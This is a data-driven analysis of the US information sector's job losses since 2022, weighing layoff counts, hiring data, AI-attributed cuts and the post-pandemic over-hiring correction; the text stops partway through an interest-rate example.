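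September's three-year high in new tech job postings was only 557 postings, or 0.2 percent, above the previous high of 271,483 in April. But CompTIA's *Tech hiring momentum continues as tech occupations and new job postings increase* (2026) reported that new postings rose in June for the sixth month in a row. That would include increases in both May and June, so September's count could be the highest in three years only if those two increases totaled fewer than 557 postings, or if Lightcast later lowered its earlier counts.

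Such revisions can be large. CompTIA first counted nearly 380,000 active postings for December 2025. A month later it described January's 465,000 as nearly 4 percent higher than the month before, which implies that it had revised December's count up to about 448,000. Small differences between months therefore mean little, but the rise in new postings from 220,000 in January to 272,000 in September is too large and steady to dismiss.

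Job sites' data also show growth, with large differences between kinds of work. HR Dive cites a report from Dice, a career site for technology workers, in which tech postings were 23 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Postings with AI in the job title rose by 173 percent, while those for software development fell by 22 percent. In CompTIA's data, by contrast, active postings for software developers grew by 32.3 percent between January and April. The two results cover different periods and may both be right if developer postings fell sharply during 2025.

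A July 2026 report by the research arm of the job site Indeed found that American postings with "artificial intelligence" in the title had more than tripled since 2022, according to HR Dive. It also found that 63 percent of AI-related job titles were outside tech occupations. Some were long-established jobs with AI added to the name. These figures measure how far AI has spread through job advertisements, so they do not show whether overall demand for technology workers is at a high.

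### Whether workers moved to other industries

Wolf Street believes that many former information sector workers now do similar work under another industry code. If so, the sector's decline would be less worrying. Several other figures provide indirect evidence on this claim.

Low unemployment among tech workers is consistent with the claim. If the roughly 120,000 jobs that the information sector lost in a year had all belonged to tech workers who then stayed unemployed, the tech unemployment rate would have risen by about 2 percentage points. CompTIA's *Latest employment data reflects drag on tech hiring as employers navigate uncertainty* gives the rate as 4 percent for November 2025, and by August 2026 it had fallen to 3.1 percent. Most of those affected must have found other work or stopped looking, unless they were not tech workers. The rate does not distinguish between people who found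 jobs in other industries and people who left the workforce.

In May, employers in professional, scientific and technical services advertised 77,799 tech jobs, almost four times the 20,063 in information and media, according to CompTIA. Manufacturers advertised 32,504, and finance and insurance companies advertised 17,162. Dice found that tech postings in finance and banking had grown by 47 percent in a year.

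Computer systems design lost about 26,000 jobs in the year to October 2026, so it did not absorb the information sector's losses on net. It is the most obvious destination for people leaving that sector, because its work is closest to a software publisher's, and it may still have hired some of them to replace workers of its own who left.

Professional and business services, the larger group that includes systems design, did grow, adding about 70,000 of the 165,000 new jobs in October, according to Marketplace's *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround* (2026). Andrew Flowers, chief economist at the recruitment technology firm Appcast, called the gain a surprise and a reversal of several years of white-collar losses. Bill Driscoll of the staffing firm Robert Half linked some of the new jobs to AI, saying that companies that had hoped to replace people with AI now wanted staff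 who could work with it.

Systems design probably contributed little to October's gain of 70,000 jobs in professional and business services. It makes up about half of CompTIA's tech industry, which grew by 7,200 jobs that month. If systems design had gained even 20,000, the other technology groups would have had to lose about 13,000, but the whole information sector lost only 1,000 and manufacturing employment rose. Most of the gain must have been in other parts of professional and business services, which range from law firms and research laboratories to temporary staffing and waste management.

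The gain also looks smaller in later data. According to Wolf Street, professional and business services added 62,000 jobs over the three months to November, including 17,000 in November. That leaves 45,000 for September and October together, so either the bureau has revised October's figure down or the group lost about 25,000 jobs in September. Over twelve months the group gained 197,000 jobs, more than the 109,000 that the information sector lost. Based on these totals, anywhere from none to all of the workers who lost those information jobs could have moved into professional and business services.

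Only records that follow individuals can show how many tech workers moved to similar jobs in other industries. The Census Bureau's Job-to-Job Flows statistics use employers' tax records to trace workers from one industry to another, but they appear after a long delay. They could eventually show how many people left the information sector for professional services in 2026, but not whether a former programmer was still programming, because they do not include occupations. For now, Wolf Street's claim that many tech workers moved to similar jobs elsewhere is plausible, but Wolf Street gives no figure to support it.

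## How the sector returned to its 2015 level

Outside the pandemic, the information sector last had about 2.74 million jobs in April 2015, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 2,742,000. Employment was higher in every later month until the pandemic. The first figure for September 2026 was 2,739,000. An exact match would be slightly before April 2015, but the difference of 3,000 jobs is far less than the survey's margin of error.

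In between, employment rose by 168,000, fell by 301,000 at the start of the pandemic, rose by 506,000 and then fell by 376,000. The table lists these turning points and the two before them. The figures for 2001 and 2011 are approximate.

| Date | Jobs in the sector | Share of all nonfarm jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2001, all-time peak | 3.72 million | 2.8% |
| 2011, low after the dot-com bust | 2.67 million | 2.0% |
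| April 2015 | 2,742,000 | 1.9% |
| February 2020, before the pandemic | 2,910,000 | 1.9% |
| May 2020, pandemic low | 2,609,000 | 2.0% |
| November 2022, second peak | 3,115,000 | 2.0% |
| September 2025 | 2,859,000 | 1.8% |
| September 2026 | 2,735,000 | 1.7% |
| November 2026 | 2,739,000 | 1.7% |

### From the dot-com peak to the pandemic

The sector has never regained its record of 3,716,000 jobs, a figure from the *US Economic Summary* table on Nevada Workforce, a state employment statistics site. The table doesn't give a month for the record, but it probably dates from around early 2001. According to Wolf Street, employment in the sector started to fall about a year after technology shares began to collapse in March 2000.

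The dot-com decline lasted about a decade. By 2011 the sector had lost more than a million jobs, or roughly 8,700 a month. The current decline has averaged 7,800 jobs a month since November 2022, so it is about as fast but has lasted less than half as long.

Some other industries were further below their record employment. According to Nevada Workforce, employment in July 2026 was 25 percent below its record in information and 35 percent below in manufacturing, while construction employment was at a record high.

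Growth after 2011 was slow. Between April 2015 and February 2020, the sector added about 2,900 jobs a month. It lost 259,000 jobs in April 2020 and reached its low in May.

Kumar's starting figure of 2.61 million jobs is from May 2020, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 2,609,000. Kumar dated the figure to March without giving a year, but in March 2020 the sector still had 2,902,000 jobs.

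In the same series, the sector had between 2,609,000 and 2,712,000 jobs from April to December 2020, fewer than in any month of 2026 so far. September's figure was therefore the lowest since December 2020, and is the lowest since 2015 only if one leaves out those nine months. Leaving them out is reasonable, since lockdowns had closed cinemas and film sets, but the news reports should have mentioned the exclusion.

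### From the 2022 peak to 2026

The sector regained its pre-pandemic level in September 2021 and continued to grow until November 2022, when it had 205,000 more jobs than in February 2020. By August 2024 employment had fallen back to 2,909,000, almost exactly the pre-pandemic figure. The sector has lost another 170,000 jobs since then, 45 percent of the total fall from the peak.

The next benchmark revision could change the year in the headline. An upward revision of 67,000, as in the earlier example, would put the September 2026 level at about 2,802,000. That would be the lowest outside the pandemic since May 2017, when the sector had 2,801,000 jobs. A downward revision of the same size would put employment at about 2,668,000, close to the low of 2011.

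The sector's share of all jobs is well below its 2015 level. The United States had about 141 million nonfarm jobs in early 2015, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and has 159 million now. If the sector had kept its 2015 share of 1.94 percent, it would have about 3.09 million jobs today, nearly as many as at its 2022 peak.

The boom also looks smaller when measured as a share of American jobs. The sector's share rose only from 1.9 percent before the pandemic to 2.0 percent at the peak, because employment in the rest of the economy was growing too. It then fell to 1.7 percent, a drop about three times as large as the rise.

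### Which industries lost the jobs

The sector has about as many jobs in 2026 as it had in 2015, but they are distributed differently among its industries. Telecommunications companies employed roughly 800,000 people in 2015 and employ 559,000 now. Because the sector's total has barely changed, its other five industries must together have gained more than 200,000 jobs. The split among those five is less certain because the bureau had to estimate their 2015 employment when it changed the industry codes.

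The latest twelve months are easier to break down. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives these figures for October 2025 and October 2026.

| Component industry | October 2025 | October 2026 | Change | Change in percent | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications | 594,100 | 559,100 | −35,000 | −5.9% | 30% |
| Computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting | 480,700 | 454,800 | −25,900 | −5.4% | 22% |
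| Publishing, including software | 903,500 | 880,000 | −23,500 | −2.6% | 20% |
| Film and sound recording | 348,000 | 328,400 | −19,600 | −5.6% | 17% |
| Broadcasting and content providers | 342,800 | 327,600 | −15,200 | −4.4% | 13% |
| Web search portals, libraries, archives and other information services | 183,700 | 184,300 | +600 | +0.3% | −1% |
| Total | 2,852,800 | 2,734,200 | −118,600 | −4.2% | 100% |

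Telecommunications lost the most jobs and shrank fastest. It has a fifth of the sector's employment but accounts for nearly a third of the loss. Publishing, the largest component, shrank by only 2.6 percent, although growth at some publishers may hide larger losses at others.

Information technology in the everyday sense probably accounts for less than half of the year's loss. Hosting and search lost 25,300 jobs, or 21 percent of the total. If all the jobs lost in publishing were at software companies, the IT loss would be 48,800 jobs, or 41 percent. Social networks and streaming services are counted under broadcasting and content providers, and if they accounted for all of that industry's loss too, the share would be 54 percent.

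Cloud Y divides the sector into media, which includes software publishers, and a technical side made up of telecommunications, hosting and search. Media accounts for most of the jobs lost since 2022, but the past year's losses were split almost evenly, with 58,300 in media and 60,300 on the technical side. The technical side's share of the decline has therefore grown, mainly because of job losses in telecommunications and at data centre operators.

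The industry with the largest loss changes from month to month. In August, data processing and hosting lost the most, 8,000 jobs by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate, followed by publishing with 7,000 and broadcasting and content providers with 5,000. In September, telecommunications lost the most. In October, publishing lost 4,100 jobs, but film gained 3,200, and the sector hardly changed. A single month's breakdown is therefore weak evidence for any one explanation of the decline.

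In October 2026, the unemployment rate among people who last worked in the information sector was 6.4 percent, the highest of any industry group in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' table. The rate for all workers was 3.9 percent, and CompTIA's rate for tech occupations had been 3.1 percent in August. The lower rate for tech occupations suggests that many of the sector's unemployed are not technology workers. The sector also includes film crews, who are often between projects.

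The 6.4 percent rate comes from a small sample. It represents 171,000 unemployed people, based on fewer than 80 in the household survey. The margin of error is roughly 1.2 percentage points, so the true rate could be from about 5 to nearly 8 percent. Even the lower figure is above the rate for all workers.

### Declines with older or separate causes

Employment in the sector peaked in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Cloud Y argues that the payroll data do not support the idea that generative AI started the decline, and the history of three industries in the sector gives reason for caution about it.

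Telecommunications has been shrinking since 2001, when it had about 1.4 million jobs. It has since lost roughly 840,000, which is more than four fifths of the whole sector's decline from its all-time peak. Households gave up landlines, newer networks needed fewer people to install and repair them, and companies merged and cut duplicate staff.

This long decline explains much of the industry's latest loss, but perhaps not all of it. Telecommunications has lost a little over 20,000 jobs a year on average since 2015, but it lost 35,000 in the year to October 2026. If the earlier trend had continued, about 14,000 of those jobs would still exist. More recent causes of the extra losses could include AI in customer service or ordinary cost-cutting, but the payroll figures do not show why jobs were lost.

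Newspapers began to decline even earlier. Their publishers employed about 458,000 people in 1990 and about 183,000 in 2016, a fall of 60 percent, as readers and advertisers moved to the internet. For much of that time, job growth in software hid the loss, because employment statistics count both industries as publishing. The newspaper industry is now too small to lose jobs on that scale again, so it can explain only a modest part of the sector's decline since 2022.

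The decline in film is more recent. American screenwriters went on strike in May 2023 and actors in July, and both strikes had ended by mid-November. The payroll survey does not count strikers who receive no pay for an entire pay period, or camera operators, drivers and other crew whom studios lay off because filming has stopped.

Strikes usually cause a brief dip in employment figures. In May 2016, during a strike at the telephone company Verizon, employment in the information sector fell by 38,000. It rose by 50,000 the next month, when the strikers were back at work. In 2023, by contrast, the sector lost 92,000 jobs between April and October and had regained only 12,000 by January 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

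Most of the jobs lost during the strikes did not come back after the strikes ended. Some were in other industries that were cutting staff at the same time. In film, studios had begun to spend less on new streaming series, and they moved some production to countries with lower costs or larger subsidies. The industry was still losing jobs three years later (see the table above). AI was one of the issues in the strikes, but the drop in production is enough to explain most of the early losses.

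### How fast the sector is losing jobs

The decline was fastest in the first year after the peak, slowed for two years and then accelerated in 2026. The table compares the current figures with those the Bureau of Labor Statistics had published by December 2025, before its last benchmark revision.

| Twelve months to November | Change before the revision | Change on current figures | Current average per month |
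|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | −153,000 | −153,000 | −12,800 |
| 2024 | −25,000 | −77,000 | −6,400 |
| 2025 | −12,000 | −37,000 | −3,100 |
| 2026 | | −109,000 | −9,100 |

The revision raised the sector's estimated job loss over the two years to November 2025 from 37,000 to 114,000, and lowered the employment level for that month from 2,915,000 to 2,848,000. The earlier figures had made the sector seem almost stable, so anyone who concluded in 2025 that the correction was over was relying on employment estimates that were too high.

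The acceleration in 2026 is probably real. The official margin of error for a yearly change is 39,900, so the margin for the difference between two separate years is:

39,900 × √2 ≈ 56,000

The sector lost 37,000 jobs in the year to November 2025 and 109,000 in the following year. That increase of 72,000 is more than chance would normally produce. The next benchmark revision is also unlikely to change the finding that the loss grew. If it raised the level for March 2026 by 67,000, the first year would show a gain of about 8,000 jobs and the second a loss of 87,000. A downward revision of the same size would make the two losses 82,000 and 131,000.

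Four months account for most of the loss in the latest year. On current figures, the sector lost 50,000 jobs in January and February 2026, 32,000 in August and September, and 27,000 in the other eight months combined. Employment has been nearly flat since September, but two months are too few to tell whether the decline has stopped.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' averages also suggest that job losses accelerated. In its report for February, which TechRepublic quoted, the bureau said the sector had lost an average of 5,000 jobs a month over the previous twelve months. In its report for August, it gave an average of 8,000. The yearly loss of 120,000 reported for September works out at 10,000 a month.

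These averages make the growth in losses look steadier than it was, because they cover overlapping periods. The periods behind the 8,000 and 10,000 figures share ten months. The average rose because the much larger losses of August and September 2026 replaced those of August and September 2025, which were 1,000 each. By November the average had fallen to 9,100.

Later revisions have changed the figures for individual months by more than the difference between these averages. TechRepublic reported a loss of 11,000 jobs in February, which was the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate. The bureau now estimates that the loss was 23,000. At the time, that would have been one of the worst monthly losses since early 2023.

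Mixing figures from before and after the benchmark revision causes larger errors. CEIC, a commercial data service, lists the pre-revision figure of 918,400 publishing jobs for December 2025. Subtracting the October 2026 figure of 880,000 gives a loss of 38,400 jobs in ten months, whereas the revised series shows a loss of 23,500 over twelve months.

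## Layoffs, weak hiring and the reasons employers give

The payroll survey gives only the net job change, so it cannot show how many people lost their jobs. A sector can shrink by 100,000 jobs in a year without a single layoff, if that many people resign or retire and nobody replaces them. It can also lay off several hundred thousand people and still grow. The arithmetic is:

change in employment = hires − layoffs − resignations − other departures

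The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates every term on the right-hand side from its Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), which samples about 21,000 workplaces each month. The technical note to its *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) for July counts firings for cause and the end of seasonal or short-term jobs as layoffs. A camera operator whose contract ends when filming does is therefore counted as a layoff, then as a hire when the next film starts. Other departures are mainly retirements, deaths and transfers to another site of the same company.

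In June 2026, employers in the information sector hired 73,000 people and laid off 54,000. Another 28,000 people resigned and 3,000 left for other reasons:

73,000 − 54,000 − 28,000 − 3,000 = −12,000

The next table shows the same calculation for the following three months. The hires are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hires levels and rates by industry and region, seasonally adjusted*, the departures from its *Total separations levels and rates by industry and region, seasonally adjusted*, and the layoffs from its *Layoffs and discharges levels and rates by industry and region, seasonally adjusted*.

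| Month of 2026 | Hires | All departures | Layoffs among them | Hires minus departures | Payroll survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 62,000 | 70,000 | 38,000 | −8,000 | +4,000 |
| August | 70,000 | 92,000 | 42,000 | −22,000 | −21,000 |
| September | 94,000 | 91,000 | 46,000 | +3,000 | −11,000 |
| Total | 226,000 | 253,000 | 126,000 | −27,000 | −28,000 |

The two surveys differ in July and September but nearly match over the three months. The monthly figures differ partly because JOLTS covers the whole calendar month, while the payroll survey compares one mid-month pay period with the next. The bureau adjusts JOLTS to keep it in line with the payroll survey, so the close match in the totals is not independent confirmation.

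The JOLTS sample is also small. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hires estimated rate and level changes between April 2026 and May 2026*, a monthly change in the sector's hires must be about 32,000 to be statistically significant. September's increase of 24,000 is below that threshold.

Layoffs can be a poor guide to changes in employment, as they were in October. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) for October, released on December 1, showed that layoffs in the information sector rose by 25,000, to about 71,000 if September's first estimate still stands. Total departures reached 111,000, up from 81,000 a year earlier. Yet the payroll survey showed a loss of only 1,000 jobs in October and a gain of 1,000 in November. If both surveys are right, employers must have hired almost as many people as left.

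### Fewer hires until 2025, more layoffs in 2026

The table gives yearly totals for each part of the equation. The last row doubles the figures for April to September 2026 to give an annual rate.

| Year | Hires | Layoffs | Resignations and other departures | Hires minus departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,135,000 | 465,000 | 639,000 | +31,000 |
| 2022 | 1,270,000 | 451,000 | 702,000 | +117,000 |
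| 2023 | 874,000 | 399,000 | 611,000 | −136,000 |
| 2024 | 904,000 | 395,000 | 577,000 | −68,000 |
| 2025 | 903,000 | 447,000 | 515,000 | −59,000 |
| 2026, yearly pace | 912,000 | 558,000 | 460,000 | −106,000 |

Layoffs cannot explain why the sector went from growth in 2022 to decline in 2025. Employers laid off 4,000 fewer people in 2025 than in 2022, and 18,000 fewer than in 2019. But they also hired 29 percent fewer people than in 2022, and 20 percent fewer than in 2019. The 2019 figures come from an older Bureau of Labor Statistics release than the others, but the 2022 totals in the two releases differ by no more than 3,000.

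Hiring fell partly because fewer people resigned, which left employers with fewer vacancies to fill. Resignations dropped from 612,000 in 2022 to 437,000 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This doesn't explain the whole decline in hiring, because hires also fell relative to resignations. Hires exceeded resignations by 582,000 in 2019, 658,000 in 2022 and 466,000 in 2025.

Hiring in 2026 stayed at about its 2025 pace, while layoffs rose by a quarter, from about 37,000 a month to 46,500. Fewer people resigned, which offset about half of the increase. The faster decline in employment in 2026 therefore came from layoffs, unlike the decline in the previous three years.

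The increase in layoffs is only just large enough to be distinguishable from chance. The bureau described October's rise of 25,000 as an increase, so its threshold for a monthly change in layoffs can be no higher than that. If errors in different months are independent, the margin for comparing a six-month average with a twelve-month average is at most:

25,000 × √((1/6 + 1/12) ÷ 2) ≈ 8,800

The rise was about 9,300 a month. Layoffs were also higher in October and January, which fall outside the comparison. In January, employers laid off 58,000 people before seasonal adjustment, compared with 39,000 in January 2025.

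Employers in the sector had 96,000 openings at the end of July 2026, down from 157,000 a year earlier and an average of 224,000 in 2022. CompTIA reported a three-year high in technology job postings, but most of those postings are from employers in other sectors.

Layoffs affect people already working in the sector, while a hiring freeze mostly hurts people trying to enter it, including graduates. Companies don't have to announce a hiring freeze, so news coverage of layoffs missed most of what changed between 2022 and 2025.

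### What a layoff announcement counts

The most widely quoted count of job cuts comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that companies pay to help dismissed employees find new work. Each month it adds up the cuts that US-based employers have announced. Blumenfeld (2026) published the November figures in *Challenger Report* on December 3.

| Announced cuts | January–November 2025 | January–November 2026 | Change |
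|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | 1,170,821 | 692,510 | −41% |
| Technology | 153,536 | 178,450 | +16% |
| Media | 17,163 | 6,305 | −63% |
| Government | about 300,000 | 23,794 | −92% |
| Attributed to AI, all industries | about 55,000 | 142,393 | +160% |

Technology companies announced 26 percent of all job cuts, more than any other industry. But in November they announced 6,949, which was 44 percent fewer than a year earlier and less than half their monthly average for 2026. The fall in the total for all industries is weak evidence of a change among private employers, because more than half of it comes from government, where cuts in 2025 were exceptionally high.

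Announcements cover only a small part of all layoffs. American employers laid off or discharged 21.2 million people in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but announced about 1.2 million cuts. Most layoffs are at small firms or are too routine for a press release.

The announced cuts in technology also do not add up to the information sector's net loss, because Challenger classifies whole companies rather than individual workplaces. Its count of cuts by "US-based" employers may also include jobs in other countries, since an American company with staff abroad may announce a single worldwide figure.

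Employers also announce job cuts before making them. Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, said in November 2026 that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. That month Challenger counted 16,807 cuts at consumer products companies, the most since at least 2012. It also counted 15,790 cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Challenger probably recorded most of the four-year plan in that one month and state, although the company has factories in many states and countries. The eventual number of cuts is also uncertain, since a 30 percent reduction would eliminate 50 percent more jobs than a 20 percent one.

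Some announced cuts never happen, because business improves or a new chief executive drops the plan. Companies also sometimes lay people off and then hire others for the same or different work. Microsoft had about 228,000 employees in June 2025, the same as a year earlier, despite laying off thousands during that year.

Suppose a software company announces 10,000 job cuts, spread evenly over two years. If 4,000 of the jobs are in the United States and 3,000 of those are at workplaces in the information sector, the sector should lose 1,500 jobs in the first year. If the company refills 500 of them, the official count of the sector's jobs falls by 1,000 that year, a tenth of the announced total.

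### Cuts that employers attribute to AI

Challenger has tracked AI as a separate reason for job cuts since 2023. Employers had cited it for 214,218 cuts by the end of November 2026, two thirds of them in 2026, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), published by the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. From January to November, AI accounted for about 5 percent of all announced cuts in 2025 and 21 percent in 2026.

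Challenger classifies each job cut by the reason the employer gives and has no access to the internal decisions behind it. When a company mentions weak sales, a reorganisation and AI in the same statement, the classification depends on which one the company emphasises.

The monthly AI count varies widely. It rose to 20,992 in November, more than sixteen times the October figure, which must have been about 1,300 or less. One or two large announcements can produce such a jump without a matching change in AI's ability to replace workers. If Challenger put the Procter & Gamble plan under AI, that plan alone could account for most of the increase.

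November's AI cuts also have little to do with the information sector. Technology companies announced only 6,949 cuts for any reason, so at least 14,000 of the 20,992 AI cuts were in other industries. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) likewise reported that more employers outside technology had linked cuts to automation. In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, gave consumer products makers and insurers as examples. Even in November, employers attributed more cuts to market and economic conditions (a third) than to AI (28 percent).

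Employers have laid off about 1.7 million people a month in 2026, or roughly 19 million from January to November. The 142,393 job cuts attributed to AI would be less than 1 percent of that total, even if companies had already carried out all of them.

### The argument that employers exaggerate AI's role

Critics of these figures say that many employers blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, a practice they call "AI washing". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in February 2026 that some companies were doing this, but that AI was also displacing some workers. OpenAI sells AI and has an interest in not being blamed for unemployment.

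Oxford Economics, a consultancy, argued in a January 2026 report that companies have an incentive to attribute layoffs to AI. Citing AI makes a company sound efficient and modern, while citing overhiring admits a mistake and citing weak sales gives investors bad news. The consultancy suspected that some firms were presenting ordinary layoffs as good news.

Companies with an incentive to mislead can usually get away with it, because outsiders do not see which tasks the dismissed employees did or whether software now does them. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports a test from Challenger and Lightcast that a plan citing AI should name the work that AI changes. Procter & Gamble's plan at least identifies a part of the business, which is more specific than a statement that AI allows "leaner teams".

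The argument also needs another cause that could explain the cuts. Technology companies have several, including excess staff from the pandemic boom, the cost of data centres and cheaper labour abroad. Their existence does not prove that they were decisive in a particular case, since a company may have too many employees and also need fewer because of AI.

Finally, critics argue that AI is not yet doing enough work to explain the cuts. The best evidence for this comes from surveys of executives. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported that it had not affected their employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years.

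The survey is strong evidence against large job losses across the economy up to early 2026, but weaker evidence about the information sector. Most of the firms surveyed are in other industries, and deep cuts at a few dozen large technology companies would barely change an average over thousands of firms. AI systems have also improved considerably since the survey.

Davenport and Srinivasan surveyed about 1,000 executives worldwide and published the results in *Harvard Business Review* in January 2026. Of those surveyed, 21 percent said their organisation had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2 percent said it had made large cuts because of AI already in use. Another 29 percent said their organisation was hiring fewer people than usual in anticipation of AI.

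These answers only partly fit the charge of AI washing. An executive who lays off 500 people because AI should soon be able to do their work is giving a sincere reason, but AI has not yet displaced anyone. Employment still falls by 500, and if AI turns out not to be able to do the work, the company will have to rehire or do less. A count like Challenger's cannot distinguish between these anticipatory cuts, cuts falsely attributed to AI, and real displacement.

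In the Challenger totals, cuts attributed to AI rose by about 88,000 between the first eleven months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, while technology cuts rose by only 25,000. The difference of 63,000 must come from other industries or from technology companies that cited AI where they had previously given another reason. Such a switch by technology companies could be AI washing or reflect a real change in the cause of layoffs, and the totals are not enough to distinguish between the two.

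### Why employers may also hide AI's role

Employers also have reasons not to mention AI. Blaming it for layoffs may frighten the remaining staff, provoke unions and draw political attention. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees in June 2025 that AI would reduce the company's corporate workforce over the next few years. When Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts that October, Jassy attributed them to culture and said they were not really driven by AI or money. Outsiders cannot tell which statement better describes the cuts.

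A larger omission from Challenger's count is hiring. If a company lets AI handle customer questions and does not replace the 200 people who resign from its call centre each year, employment falls by 200 a year without an announcement. The count would miss this even if every employer were honest. Since weak hiring accounts for the sector's decline up to 2025, this gap could matter more than any exaggeration in the announcements. But companies also hire less when money is tight or they already have too many staff, so weak hiring alone is not evidence of AI's effect.

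The count of job cuts that employers attribute to AI may therefore overstate layoffs due to AI and understate the total number of jobs lost to it. It does not set an upper or lower limit on displacement in the information sector.

### Rules on reporting AI layoffs

Governments could get better information by requiring employers to report the reason for layoffs. New York was the first state to try this. Employers there with at least 50 full-time staff must generally give the state 90 days' notice of large layoffs. Since March 2025, the notice form has included a box to tick if "technological innovation or automation" is a reason. Employers who tick it must name the technology, such as AI or robots.

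Bloomberg News reported in early 2026, almost a year after the change, that none of the roughly 160 companies that had filed notices, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had ticked the box. Employers across the country publicly attributed about 55,000 job cuts to AI in 2025.

Supporters of the AI-washing argument can say that companies stop crediting AI for layoffs once they have to answer on an official form. Opponents can say that companies conceal AI's role when admitting it might have legal or political consequences. The form cannot settle the matter, because the state relies on the employer's own answer. It also covers only large layoffs, so it omits positions that employers decide not to fill.

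A federal bill would go further. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require major companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many positions they had left unfilled. The department would publish the results.

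The figures on unfilled positions would be the most useful part, because no existing source has them. They would also be the hardest to collect, since the law would still depend on employers' own judgement, and a manager who leaves a post vacant in a year of budget cuts may not know whether AI was the reason. The Senate sent the bill to committee. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

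## The correction after the pandemic hiring boom

The main explanation that does not involve AI is that technology companies cut back after a hiring boom during the pandemic. In 2020 and 2021, they hired to meet a surge in online demand, and very low interest rates made it easy to pay the new staff. In 2022 the surge ended and interest rates rose, so companies stopped expanding and began cutting jobs. A tax change that took effect the same year also made software developers more expensive to employ.

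### Hiring for demand that did not last

The table gives worldwide headcounts from the companies' own reports. The 2019 and 2022 figures are for the end of each company's financial year.

| Company | 2019 | 2022 | Latest | Change 2019–2022 | Change since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 798,000 | 1,541,000 | 1,576,000 (December 2025) | +93% | +2% |
| Alphabet (Google) | 119,000 | 190,000 | 191,000 (December 2025) | +60% | 0% |
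| Microsoft | 144,000 | 221,000 | 228,000 (June 2025) | +53% | +3% |
| Meta | 45,000 | 86,000 | 75,000 (June 2026) | +92% | −13% |
| Apple | 137,000 | 164,000 | 166,000 (September 2025) | +20% | +1% |

Amazon's growth was the most extreme. Richter (2026) calculates in *Despite 4 Years of Mass-Layoffs at Alphabet & Amazon, Headcount Rose* that the company added 810,000 people in 2020 and 2021. However, most of its employees work in warehouses and delivery, outside the information sector.

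Several chief executives later admitted that they had misjudged demand. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta announced more than 11,000 job cuts on November 9, 2022. In *Mark Zuckerberg's Message to Meta Employees*, Zuckerberg (2022) explained that online commerce had grown quickly at the start of the pandemic and that Meta had increased its investments because it, like many others, expected the faster growth to be permanent. "I got this wrong," he wrote. The Hustle (2022), a business newsletter, pointed out that Tobi Lütke of Shopify, which provides software for online shops, had used the same words in July.

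The payments company Stripe cut about 14 percent of its staff that November, returning it to its February headcount of almost 7,000. In *CEO Patrick Collison's email to Stripe employees*, Collison wrote that the company had "overhired for the world we're in". In January 2023, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced about 12,000 job cuts. Google's *A difficult decision to set us up for the future* attributes them to two years of hiring "for a different economic reality".

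These statements are fairly good evidence because the companies were admitting expensive mistakes. The Shopify, Stripe and Meta letters also came out before ChatGPT, when blaming generative AI instead was not yet an option. But the companies also gave reasons other than over-hiring. Zuckerberg, for example, mentioned a weaker economy, more competition and the loss of data that Meta had used to target advertisements.

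Meta and Stripe cut their recruiting departments especially hard because they planned to hire fewer people the next year. That fits the turnover figures for the information sector, where the decline up to 2025 came from weak hiring rather than a rise in layoffs.

According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, Apple's headcount grew by 6 percent a year from 2019 to 2022, slower than the 8 percent a year of the previous five years, and the company had announced no layoffs when the other large companies were cutting jobs. The newspaper also found that hiring in computer systems design had not sped up during the pandemic, and over the past year that industry has shrunk much less than the information sector. Both cases are consistent with the over-hiring explanation, though one company and one industry are limited evidence.

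The first wave of layoffs reversed only a small part of the boom. Michigan Public (2023), a public radio station, reported that Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had eliminated at least 51,000 jobs by late January 2023. The ten companies with the largest announced cuts had added about 875,000 employees since 2019 and cut roughly 90,000, according to fDi Intelligence, a publication on foreign investment.

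Poleg found in *The Post-Hiring-Boom Scorecard* that only two of the five large companies in the table ended 2025 below their peak headcount. Going by the companies' reports, those two are Amazon and Meta. In the correction, the other three stopped growing and partly replaced one group of workers with another. The headcounts are worldwide, so American employment at these companies may have fallen while employment elsewhere grew.

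### How higher interest rates reduce hiring

The US Federal Reserve kept its main interest rate close to zero from March 2020 to March 2022, then raised it to between 5.25 and 5.5 percent by July 2023.

Higher rates hurt most where profits lie far in the future. Money earned later is worth less than money today, because money today can earn interest in the meantime. The value today of a future payment, its present value, is:

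present value = payment ÷ (1 + interest rate)^years

Suppose a start-up pays an engineer $200,000 this year to build a product that will earn $300,000 in eight years. At interest rates of 2 and 7 percent, the product is worth:

300,000 ÷ 1.02⁸ ≈ $256,000

300,000 ÷ 1.07⁸ ≈ $175,000

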